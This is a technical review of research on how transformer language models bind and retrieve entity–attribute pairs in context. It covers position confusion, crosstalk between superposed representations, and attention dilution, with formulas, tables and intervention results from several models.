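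The width of the curve depends on where the positional signal points:

σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ,

where n is the number of groups and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. This lets the curve be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle.

An example with made-up weights shows why the width matters. Suppose the right answer is in group 10 of 20, the positional weight is 10, and the other two signals are absent. With a width of 0.5, the right answer scores 7.98 and each neighbour scores 1.08. Softmax makes the right answer e^(7.98 − 1.08), or about 990, times as likely as either neighbour.

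With a width of 3, the right item scores 1.33 and a neighbour scores 1.26, so the right item is only 1.07 times as likely. The curve has a fixed area, so widening it lowers the peak and raises the scores of nearby groups. Adding a lexical term of 5 for the right item brings the ratio back up to about 160.

| Width of the positional signal | Lexical term | Right item against one neighbour | Probability of the right item |
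|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 990 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | None | 1.07 to 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 160 to 1 | 94% |

In the second row, the right item is still the most likely answer, but only by a small margin. A slight disturbance could therefore make the model choose a neighbouring item, though one sharp signal is enough to prevent this.

If an intervention made the lexical term point to group 14 while the positional signal still pointed to group 10, group 14 would get a probability of 88% and group 10 about 1%. A blurred positional signal therefore has little influence when another signal contradicts it.

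To fit the formula, the researchers used Gemma 2 2B and a task about musicians, with 20 groups per list. Each of the three signals could point to any of the 20 groups, which gives 8,000 combinations. They ran 150 interventions for each combination and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the groups. They then fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on held-out ones.

They compared the predicted and actual probabilities using *Jensen–Shannon similarity*, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table shows the results for questions about the first, middle and last item in a group.

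| Version of the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact positional signal | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred positional signal only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact positional signal only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
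| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The older account, in which the model uses only an exact positional signal, averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from spreading the probability equally over all the groups. It scores low because it puts all the probability on one group, so it is completely wrong whenever the model chooses a different one.

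Treating the positional signal as imprecise raises the average fit from 0.44 to 0.76, even without the lexical and reflexive signals. Much of the older account's poor fit therefore comes from treating position as exact, and the rest comes from leaving out the other two signals. Removing either one lowers the fit most for the questions that depend on it. Without the lexical signal, the fit for the last item drops from 0.94 to 0.75, but the fit for the first item hardly changes.

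On two tasks with Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95, while the older account, which uses only the exact positional signal, did about as well as a uniform guess. The full formula's advantage therefore holds across models, but the older account is not worse than a uniform guess in all of them.

The formula predicts averages over 150 runs, so a similarity of 0.95 does not mean that it correctly predicts 95% of individual answers. The averages also can't show what the positional signal looks like in any one run. The average curve would be wide if the signal were broad every time, or if it were sharp but often centred a place or two away from the right group.

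The formula also simplifies how the signals interact by adding them together. The researchers found that when the lexical and positional signals pointed to places close together, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. When the lexical and reflexive signals pointed to places close together, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. The high scores suggest that these effects make little difference to the average probabilities.

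### More groups or more text?

The positional signal seems to weaken in longer lists mainly because they contain more groups, not because they contain more text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by padding lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. Each padded list behaved much like the unpadded list with the same number of groups, rather than like the list of 20. The padding changed the balance between the mechanisms only slightly.

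That test covers only the length of a 20-group list. In a second test, run on Gemma 2 2B with a task about objects in boxes, the researchers put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens per gap and about 10,000 in total. The filler made little difference even when it made the text ten times as long. As they added more, the lexical signal lost influence, and the model slightly more often chose the group that the positional signal indicated or one near it.

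The positional signal also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of padding, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, though it was stronger in the second half. The model therefore relied a little more on position even though position had become less reliable for much of the list.

The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text, a problem Liu and colleagues described in 2023. The explanation is plausible, but the match is only partial, because the signal was weakest from the second group to about halfway through the list rather than in the centre. The result also comes from one small model and one task, and it shows which signals the model followed after an intervention, not how often it would answer ordinary questions correctly.

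Position confusion also can't explain why filler lowered recall of a single binding in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, because there was no neighbouring entity for the model to confuse with the right one.

### Does the confusion cause errors on ordinary questions?

The interventions reveal a weakness by making the signals disagree. In an ordinary question about Tim, his place in the list, his name and the pointer to his food all lead to "tea". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made signals agree by pointing the positional signal at the same group as the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the item from that group, even in the middle of the list.

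This explains how the models could rely less on position in longer lists and still keep the accuracy of over 98% that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report for unaltered lists. The 20% figure for the middle of the list measures how often the models followed the positional signal when other signals contradicted it, not their accuracy.

The confusion should matter more when the other signals are missing. The researchers created this situation by copying in a vector from a question about someone not in the first list, such as Max, so the lexical signal had nothing to match. Gemma 2 2B then relied on position, and its answers were spread around the group that the positional signal indicated. The same thing happened when the reflexive pointer pointed to an item not in the list.

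Overwritten values could weaken the lexical signal in a similar way, because the old values match the name in the question just as well as the current one does. Similar names could also weaken it. In both cases, position confusion would predict that models often answer with a value located near the right one in the context. The evidence for overwritten values is mixed, since Guo and colleagues disagree with Chattaraj and Raj about which old values models return.

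The experiments may also exaggerate the blur between positions. The interventions move a positional signal from one list to another, and the probes have to identify the same position across many lists. If the vector for "tenth" varies slightly between lists, a signal from one list will not exactly match the tenth group in another. Within a single list, though, the question's signal and the group's marker could vary together and still match. Neither the interventions nor the probes rule this out.

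Models' ordinary errors would be the best evidence of whether they confuse neighbouring positions in practice. Ravulapalli and Chadha examined such errors in seven models and found that an entity's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, and was a better predictor than the overlap between entities' vectors. But when a model named the wrong task, that task belonged to a neighbouring entity no more often than expected by chance, which is not the pattern that position confusion predicts.

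This result does not directly contradict the interventions. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question. Their models did best on entities near the start, with no matching improvement near the end. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested only whether the wrong answers came from neighbouring positions, without accounting for the lexical and reflexive signals.

Nobody has yet run the same check on the errors the nine models make on unaltered lists of 20 groups. At 98% accuracy, it would take about 10,000 questions to collect 200 errors and see whether they cluster around the right group.

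## Do overlapping representations corrupt the answer?

Unlike position confusion, which makes a model retrieve from the wrong place, crosstalk can corrupt an answer even when the model retrieves from the right place, because the retrieved vector also contains parts of other items. Such mixing is unavoidable in a system that adds many items together in one vector. A transformer combines items only at some points, and it is less clear how often crosstalk makes it answer incorrectly. Suppressing competing content improves models' performance on one memory task. In lists of pairs, though, the overlap between entities' vectors barely helps predict which questions a model gets wrong.

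### Adding pairs together creates noise

Suppose a system has to store who loves what in a single vector of d numbers. It gives every person and every food a random code, a list of d entries that are each +1 or −1. To bind Pete to pie, it multiplies their codes entry by entry. It then adds up the products for all K pairs:

s = p₁∘f₁ + p₂∘f₂ + … + p_K∘f_K,

where p is a person's code, f is a food's code and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

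To find out what Pete loves, the system multiplies s by Pete's code. Each entry of his code times itself is 1, so his code cancels out of his own pair and leaves the code for pie. Nothing cancels in the other pairs. If Pete is third in the list, the result is

p₃∘s = f₃ + (K − 1 unwanted terms of the form p₃∘p_j∘f_j).

Each unwanted term looks like a random list of signs. The system compares the result with every food's code by multiplying the two entry by entry and averaging. Pie gets a score of 1 from its own term. Each unwanted term adds an average of d random signs, which has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The variances of the K − 1 terms add up, so the noise in pie's score has a standard deviation of

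√((K − 1)/d).

The other foods have an average score of zero and almost the same amount of noise. The system makes an error when one of them happens to score higher than pie. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), which covers systems of this kind, gives a formula for the probability P of choosing correctly among N candidates:

P = ∫ g(x) × Φ(x/σ)^(N − 1) dx.

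Here g(x) is the probability density of the right item's score, and Φ(x/σ) is the probability that a wrong item, whose noise has standard deviation σ, scores below x. The table gives the formula's results for a list of 20 pairs, with the 20 foods in the list as candidates.

| Dimensions (d) | Noise relative to the right answer | Right food chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 64% |
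| 300 | 0.25 | 96% |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | Almost always |

The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. With 20 pairs of people and foods, there would be almost no crosstalk if the codes for them made full use of those dimensions, but most answers would be wrong if the codes varied along only about 30 directions. Crosstalk therefore depends on how many dimensions the model uses to tell items apart, so the model's width is a poor guide to how much to expect.

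### How many pairs fit in one vector?

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) works out how this noise limits retrieval in general. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) gives the capacity in bits per neuron, where each neuron is one entry of the vector. A vector that holds a single item can store up to 1 bit per neuron. Adding a second item causes most of the loss, lowering the capacity to about 0.5 bits, and with many items it falls to about 0.2.

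Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved how many dimensions are enough. Their system also rounds each entry of the sum to +1 or −1. To check reliably whether a given pair is in the store, it needs a number of dimensions that grows no faster than

K × log(S/δ),

where S is the number of different symbols and δ is the failure rate the user will accept. Twice as many pairs need twice as many dimensions. The vocabulary matters much less. With a failure rate of 1%, going from a thousand symbols to a million multiplies the requirement by only 1.6.

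The rounded sum works because each of its entries still matches any stored pair slightly more than half the time. With 20 pairs, the match rate is about 59%, and a long enough vector makes the excess over 50% detectable. The rate also depends on when the system rounds. If it adds ten items and rounds once, each entry matches the first item about 62% of the time, but Clarkson and colleagues show that rounding after every addition lowers this to 50.1%, which leaves almost no trace of the first item.

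The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it describes how the requirement grows but not how many pairs a particular vector can hold. Practical designs can be much more cautious than the noise formula requires. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) assumes that a 10,000-dimensional vector can hold up to ten others. This figure is a design choice, based partly on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind.

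Frankland, Webb and Cohen, in *No Coincidence, George*, argue that the human limit is a drawback of reusing codes, such as those for colour and place, to represent unfamiliar scenes. With reuse, only the links between the codes have to be new. Such codes can also be short. Frankland and colleagues estimate that 256 binary variables can distinguish about as many states as there are atoms in the universe.

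But a shared store can hold few links when the codes are short. The researchers model the links as a Hopfield network, which stores all its patterns in one set of connections. A network of N variables can hold about N/(2 log N) patterns, or about 16 for 256 variables if the logarithm is to base 2. On a task that involves spotting changes in a display of coloured shapes, the model's accuracy begins to drop at three or four items, much as people's does.

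The argument depends on the codes being short and on all the links sharing one store. By the same formula, 4,096 variables could hold about 170 patterns. A language model could reuse its codes and still have room for long lists if those codes used that many dimensions. It also doesn't have to keep all its bindings in one store.

### Transformers combine items only at some points

In a transformer, "Pete loves pie" and "Tim loves tea" occupy different tokens, so retrieving one of 20 pairs doesn't automatically add 19 unwanted terms, as it does in the single store. Crosstalk can arise only where the model combines items, for example when an attention head averages over several foods or when one token carries information about several entities.

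Averaging causes milder interference than a single store does. Suppose a head puts half its attention on pie and divides the rest equally among 19 other foods. Each of the others enters the average at one nineteenth of pie's strength, whereas every pair enters the single store at full strength. However, many heads in many layers write to the same vector, so their unwanted contributions could build up.

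Bogdan and Lindsey studied what happens when one token carries information about several entities. They ran 10,000 prompts through Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience, without naming it. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to identify the trait of every character described so far.

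Their probe consisted of several classifiers, which they call *slots*, and a component that learned which slot to use for each character at each point in the text. If the model represented a trait the same way wherever it appeared, one slot would be enough. With one slot, the probe was right 30% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 47% with two slots and 56% with four, but hardly improved with more.

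One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous one's with high accuracy. It was less accurate for characters further back, except the first in the list, whose trait remained readable throughout. Two slots also worked much better than one in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.3 70B.

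The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the two slots read from largely separate directions. This separation reduces crosstalk, so a classifier can read information about either character from the same vector without much interference from the other.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses the prior-entity information by changing that information and observing the model's answers. They used lists of six short sentences, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", and ran 200 trials of each kind of question.

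| Question | Effect of changing the prior-entity information |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Moved the answer towards another name |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Made "yes" more likely |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character called? | None |

For the third question, they used an interchange intervention. In one run Alice was tall, and in the other she had a different trait. Copying the activations at Alice's sentence from the first run into the second made the model more likely to answer "yes". Copying the activations at Bob's sentence had almost no effect on the answer, although a probe could decode from those activations that the previous character was tall.

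The model seems to use the prior-entity slot to relate two neighbouring characters, but not to answer questions about only one of them. A vector can therefore contain information about another entity without corrupting the answer, so finding several items at one token does not by itself establish crosstalk.

### Two bindings on one token

Separate slots work when one character is current and the other is a previous one. They are less useful in the earlier example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where both characters are bound to "food".

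More dimensions would not solve this problem on their own. If the model only added codes for Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming to the vector at "food", the sum would be the same for "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and "Bob prepares and Alice consumes food", so it would not identify who prepares and who consumes. The artificial store avoids this by multiplying the two codes in each pair before adding the products, and a transformer needs some way to do the equivalent.

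Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on 100 passages made of two such sentences, with four questions about each passage. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A model that recorded only one of the two bindings at each shared word and guessed the other would score 75%, so a score of 75% would not show that a model could handle both.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent errors. Most models were nearly perfect when the researchers stated the same four facts in separate sentences. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model record one binding at each name. All three versions had the same number of facts, so the failures more likely came from crowding two bindings at one word than from the number of facts.

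Within each model family, the more capable models did better. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways in which the most successful ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, might manage it:

- They might compress each combination into a code of its own, such as one for "Alice prepares".
- They might put each person and action together in a separate slot.
- They might store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop after it, so that no token has to carry both.

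The researchers could not look inside these models to find out which is right. They also had the models answer without reasoning first, and scored only the first word of each answer. A model that reasons in writing can restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which gives each binding a token of its own.

### Suppressing the competing content

The strongest evidence that crosstalk causes errors comes from memory tasks. Xiong and colleagues found that pretrained models encode several items in entangled representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly, rather than simply copying the relevant item from the text. The models' errors were biased towards recent items. That bias alone could also be a sign of position confusion, but performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content. If that content had been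 harmless, suppressing it should have made no difference or made performance worse.

Gong describes one of these experiments, which used the *N-back* task. The model reads a sequence of letters and has to indicate whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. This requires linking letters to their positions and comparing two letters, so information about several letters has to be combined at one token.

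A formula that Gong derives shows how this could cause errors. Performance on the task is usually measured by d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 is chance. In a simple model of the decision,

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²),

where S is the signal from the right comparison, β is the bias that other letters introduce, σ_D² is the variance they add and σ_z² is the variance from everything else. The bias is negative when the other letters make a non-match look like a match.

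Suppose S is 3, β is −1 and both variances are 1. Then d′ is 2/√2, or about 1.4. Removing half of the other letters' content halves the bias and cuts their variance to a quarter, which raises d′ to 2.5/√1.25, or about 2.2. Crosstalk lowers d′ both by pushing decisions in the wrong direction and by making them less consistent.

In real models, Xiong and colleagues got a modest gain by removing a single direction that carries information about which letter appeared. When Gong repeated this across 28 combinations of model and N, d′ rose by a median of 0.11. The unmodified models had a median d′ of 0.91 when N was 4. Xiong and colleagues saw their largest gains in the weakest models, so this effect alone might matter little in a strong one.

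A single direction can hold only part of the information that distinguishes 20 letters, so a small gain does not mean that crosstalk does little harm. Gong got a much larger improvement by removing more of the competing letters' content. However, the N-back task requires a yes-or-no comparison, while a question about Pete's food requires the model to retrieve a word. Crosstalk could do more harm when a model compares items than when it only retrieves one.

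### Does overlap predict which answers are wrong?

If crosstalk between entities caused errors in lists of pairs, models should make the most errors on entities whose vectors resemble those of others in the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on seven models. They measured how much each entity's vector overlapped with the vectors of the other entities in the list, and tried to predict the models' errors from this overlap and the entity's place in the list.

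They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on list position alone scored 0.593 to 0.843, depending on the model. Adding overlap changed the score by −0.0005 to +0.0048, which is practically nothing.

Overlap didn't predict which wrong answer a model gave either. When a model named the wrong task, that task belonged to the entity with the most overlap in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. This is evidence against the simplest form of crosstalk, in which the model mixes up Ann and Pete because their vectors are alike.

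Comparisons between models give more support to the idea that overlap corrupts the answer. Across 29 models, k* (the smallest tested load at which recall is below the halfway point) tended to be higher in models whose entity vectors used more dimensions (r = 0.64) and lower in those with more overlap (r = −0.52). The median *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in use, was 25 in models with training recipes from before 2023 and 33 in newer ones. Median overlap was 0.39 in the older models and 0.18 in the newer.

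But the 29 models come from only ten families, and models in the same family tend to be alike. When Ravulapalli and Chadha accounted for this, the 95% intervals for the differences between old and new models just included zero, both for effective dimension and for overlap. The newer models also differ in their data, design and training, any of which could raise recall. Even a solid correlation between models would not explain why a given model answers one question correctly and another wrongly.

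Putting the effective dimensions of 25 and 33 into the noise formula would be a mistake, because of how the researchers obtained them and where in the text they come from. With 20 pairs, the formula would give relative noise of 0.87 and 0.76, enough to make most answers wrong.

### Effective dimension is easy to mismeasure

The usual estimate of effective dimension is the *participation ratio*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a set of vectors along their principal directions, it is

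(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the variance is spread equally over 30 directions, the ratio is 30. If one direction has 99% of the variance, the ratio is about 1.02, however many other directions the model uses. A large difference unrelated to the entities' identities can therefore hide all the smaller differences.

Position is one such difference, since the first entity always comes first, the second always comes second, and so on. In seven of the eight models that Ravulapalli and Chadha checked, position accounted for 98% to 99.9% of the variance in the entity vectors. The raw vectors had an effective dimension of at most 1.03 and an average overlap, measured as squared cosine, of 0.84 to 1.00. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that the model could barely tell two entities apart.

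When the researchers subtracted the average vector for each place, the overlap fell to between 0.006 and 0.009 in all eight models. Random vectors would overlap this much in about 110 to 170 dimensions. With 20 pairs, that would give relative noise of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, about half of what the figures of 25 and 33 imply.

A few unusually large activations can also distort the estimate of effective dimension. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate of the vector held 54% of the variance that remained after correcting for position, and the estimate was 1.3. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raised it to 35.3. With this rescaling, the estimate grew with model size, from 12.0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 81.1 in Qwen2.5-14B.

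Training makes both problems worse. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of variance due to position rose from 15% to 99% during training, and the share held by the largest coordinate rose from 0.1% to 17%. A method that gives sensible results early in training can therefore mislead on the finished model. The script that produced the figures of 25 and 33 has not survived, so no one can check exactly how they were calculated.

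More fundamentally, these vectors don't contain the bindings, because each entity comes before its task in the list. In four models, a probe on these vectors identified the entity perfectly but predicted its task correctly only 2% to 5% of the time, which is about chance (4%). The measurements show how well a model separates the entities' names, which could affect how easily it finds the right one. They don't show how much the stored pairs overlap.

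The test on individual errors has the same limitation. It is evidence against confusion between similar names, but it doesn't rule out the crosstalk that Xiong and colleagues describe, in which the contents of several items mix when the model forms its answer. If the names' vectors overlap as little as the corrected figures suggest, there was also little confusion between names to detect.

Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend repeating the measurements at the end of the question. In five models, a probe at that position identified the retrieved task 51% to 86% of the time, so the vector there contains the result of the binding. If crosstalk causes the errors, traces of other entities' tasks should be stronger in that vector when the model answers wrongly, and removing those traces should restore the right answer.

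## Does attention miss the right item, or find it and misread it?

Both happen. When models miss a match in a short sequence of letters, their attention is usually on the right letter and the error comes later in the computation. When a competing item also fits the question, attention tends to go to that item instead. In very long inputs, the right item can get so little attention that it has almost no effect on the answer.

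### More competitors leave less attention for the right item

Suppose an attention head is looking for Pete's food in a list of n foods, and gives "pie" a score that exceeds each of the others by g. Softmax weights each item in proportion to e raised to its score, so every other food gets e^(−g) times as much weight as pie. Since the weights add up to one, pie's weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−g)).

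The formula is the same as for overwritten values, except that every other item now competes with pie. With a gap of 5, each competitor gets less than 1% of pie's weight. This hardly matters in a list of 20, but in a list of 1,000, the 999 competitors together get nearly seven times as much weight as pie.

| Items (n) | Weight on the right item with a gap of 5 | Gap needed to keep the weight at 0.89 |
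|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.0 |

To keep the attention weight constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of competitors. With ten times as many competitors, the gap has to be larger by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

A trained transformer can't widen the gap indefinitely. Veličković and colleagues prove this from the model's finite vocabulary. The layers apply continuous functions to a limited set of starting vectors, so their outputs are bounded, and so are the attention scores. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, none of n items can have a weight above e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The proof covers every head that attends to the whole input, but it doesn't give the input length at which the loss starts to matter.

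That depends on δ, the difference between a head's highest and lowest attention scores, which varies widely between heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 across heads. A head with that δ could put at most about 7% of its attention on one token, even if all the others had the lowest score. But δ reached 14.8 in one head, which could put over 99% on one token. The average head is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can still retrieve an item.

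The researchers also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. In large sets, the head sometimes gave its highest score to the wrong item, so dilution was not the only cause of the errors.

Longer lists make that kind of mistake more likely. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analysed a simple model in which the competitors' scores vary randomly. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages about 3.2. Ghaffari and colleagues proved that retrieval in their model stays accurate only if the right item's lead grows at least as fast as the square root of log n, where n is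 the number of competitors.

Other analyses give different growth rates. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the rate depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Attention may need less sharpening to pick the right item from a thousand unrelated words than from a few dozen foods that all look like plausible answers.

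### Remedies for dilution

One remedy is to sharpen attention as the input grows. Scalable softmax, as *TabICLv2* (2026) explains, multiplies every attention score by s × log n, where n is the number of items and each head learns its own s. If the right item's score then exceeds every other score by 5 with 20 items, the gap grows to 8.8 with 200 and 11.5 with 1,000. The right item's weight rises from 0.89 to 0.97 and 0.99 instead of falling. Developers can train a model with this method from the start or, as *SharpDraft* (2026) notes, swap it into a finished model.

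But if a wrong item has the highest score, sharpening gives that item more attention. Attention heads differ in how much sharpening they need, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single length-dependent factor can't suit them all.

Veličković and colleagues tried adjusting the sharpness of a head's attention according to how spread out it already was. In their small model, this raised accuracy with 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the adjustment worked better, improving results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

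In *sigmoid attention*, the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each item's weight is computed separately, so adding an item doesn't reduce the weights of the others. But the unwanted items still contribute to the output, and Veličković and colleagues warn that this approach makes it harder for a model to rank items.

*Top-k attention* keeps only the k highest-scoring items. This stops extra competitors from diluting the right item, but the head loses that item completely if it isn't among the top k. When top-k was used to speed up an existing model, *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) found sizeable errors in the attention output even with a perfect choice of the top items, because the many low-scoring items had mattered together.

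In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to pick out which of 256 documents answers a question, then tested it with up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. On questions from the MS MARCO dataset, it chose the right document 96% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

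They traced the collapse to dilution. At the layer where the model began to settle on an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 19% with 2,500 and 1% with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, but with 10,000 documents nearly all of it came from the wrong ones.

The table shows how often each version chose the right document from the largest collection. The *sink* adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so a head can leave some of its weight unused. The top-256 version drops all but the 256 most promising documents partway through the model. The last row shows a conventional search system built from the same base model.

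| Version | HotpotQA questions | MS MARCO questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Sink | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Scalable softmax | 57% | about 17% |
| Top 256 documents | 79% | 19% |
| Conventional search | 80% | 20% |

Scalable softmax and the top-256 version both reduce the influence of competitors, so their success supports the diagnosis. But attention also missed the right document more often as the number of documents grew. At least one head in that layer ranked it first for 98% of questions with 500 documents, 51% with 2,500, and 8% with 10,000.

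In a list of eight bindings, by contrast, a gap of 5 would give the right item 96% of the attention, so the number of competitors could hardly explain the large losses that Ravulapalli and Chadha found at that load. But a gap of 1 would give it just 28%. To find out whether a model's attention is too imprecise, researchers have to look at where it goes when the model makes a mistake.

### Matching letters from memory

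Gong did this with the N-back task, in which the model judges whether each letter in a sequence matches the *target*, the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "k, r, k" is a match. In "k, r, t, k" it is not, because the first k is three places back, which makes it a lure.

Gong compared two explanations for why models get worse at this task as N grows. On the *precision* account, attention can't single out the target, so some of it falls on neighbouring letters. On the *interference* account, attention reaches the target, but crosstalk from other letters corrupts the decision. Lures would cause errors under either account, so the wrong answers alone can't show which is correct.

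The study used 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three worked examples and a test sequence of 24 letters. After each letter, Gong measured how strongly the model preferred "match" to "no match". The prompt showed the correct answer for every earlier letter, so one mistake couldn't lead to another.

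Gong calculated d′ from how often a model says "match" when there is one (its hit rate) and when there isn't (its false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with an 81% hit rate and a 23% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0.88 + 0.74, or about 1.6. Always answering "no match" would be right most of the time, but it would give a d′ of zero.

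The median d′ fell from 2.57 when N was 1 to 0.52 when N was 6. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, d′ fell from 4.28 to 1.15. When N was 2, models wrongly answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Confusion about the instructions could explain some of this. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weaker models scored poorly on N-back partly because they didn't understand the task or didn't stick to it. Gong checked whether the models were using the wrong value of N. In 76 of 90 cases, their answers best fitted the rule for the correct N, and the exceptions were all small models with N at 4 or more.

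### Where attention goes when models are wrong

Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most, using interchange interventions between sequences that differed only in the target letter. For the top five heads in each model, he then compared the attention on the target's line with the attention on the lines just before and after it. He counted attention as on target if the target's line got at least as much as each neighbouring line.

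When the models overlooked a match, attention was off target in a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of cases for N = 2, 3 and 4, about as often as when they got the match right. In 41% to 57% of the overlooked matches, attention was on target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, the output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

The pattern reversed for lures. In 91% to 96% of the cases where a lure fooled a model, a neighbouring line got more attention than the target, and that line was usually the lure's. Gong explains that the heads search for the current letter, which leads them to a lure that contains it. On this reading, the model errs by treating the lure as a match.

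But the precision account also predicts attention to the wrong line. It would be useful to compare these errors with cases where the models correctly rejected the lure. If attention went to the lure just as often in those cases, where it went couldn't explain the errors.

To test whether the models had the information needed to reject lures, Gong trained a probe to distinguish lures from matches. The probe's median AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 1.00 when N was 2 and 0.98 when N was 3, while the models' preferences scored 0.63 and 0.58. The probe also identified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches when N was 2, and 86% when N was 3.

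This shows that the activations contained the matching letter's position, but comparing a trained probe with the model's answer favors the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give the example of a model that chooses between two answers. It always scores the first answer 0, and it scores the second −1 when that answer is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model therefore always picks the first answer, even though the second score always indicates which answer is right. A probe could be more accurate than the model even if the model's final scores had lost no information.

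In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test on binding errors in Pythia-1.4B, a classifier given the final activations did no better than one given only the scores of the possible answers. Gong's comparison is somewhat fairer than comparing a probe with a final answer, because it uses the strength of the model's preference.

Another reason for caution is that the criterion for being on target is lenient. A head that put 10% of its attention on the target and 9% on each neighbour would pass, although that is close to the imprecision described in the first account.

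Some models also differed greatly from the medians. In Qwen2.5-14B, attention was off target on 68% of overlooked matches when N was 2 and 51% when N was 3. GPT-2 Large, which Gong left out of the medians because its main heads attended to none of the three lines, had similar figures. Larger models seem to spread the task over more heads, so the five that Gong measured may not show much about where the rest of Qwen2.5-14B's attention went. The evidence on attention is therefore weakest for the largest model.

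### Sharpening attention and removing competing letters

Gong therefore tested both explanations by changing the models' activations. If attention is too imprecise, sharpening it should help. He sharpened the three most important heads by making the gaps between their scores 1.5 times as large, which raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Making the gaps half as large lowered it by 0.32. When he changed every head at once, slightly flatter attention was often best, and sharper attention was best in only 2 of 30 cases.

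To test interference, he found the directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters. He then removed half of this letter information from every earlier line except the target's, at every layer. The table covers models with N from 2 to 4, except for the last row, which covers only 2 and 3.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three main heads | +0.05 |
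| Remove half the letter information from other lines | +0.60 |
| Remove half the information along random directions instead | −0.03 |
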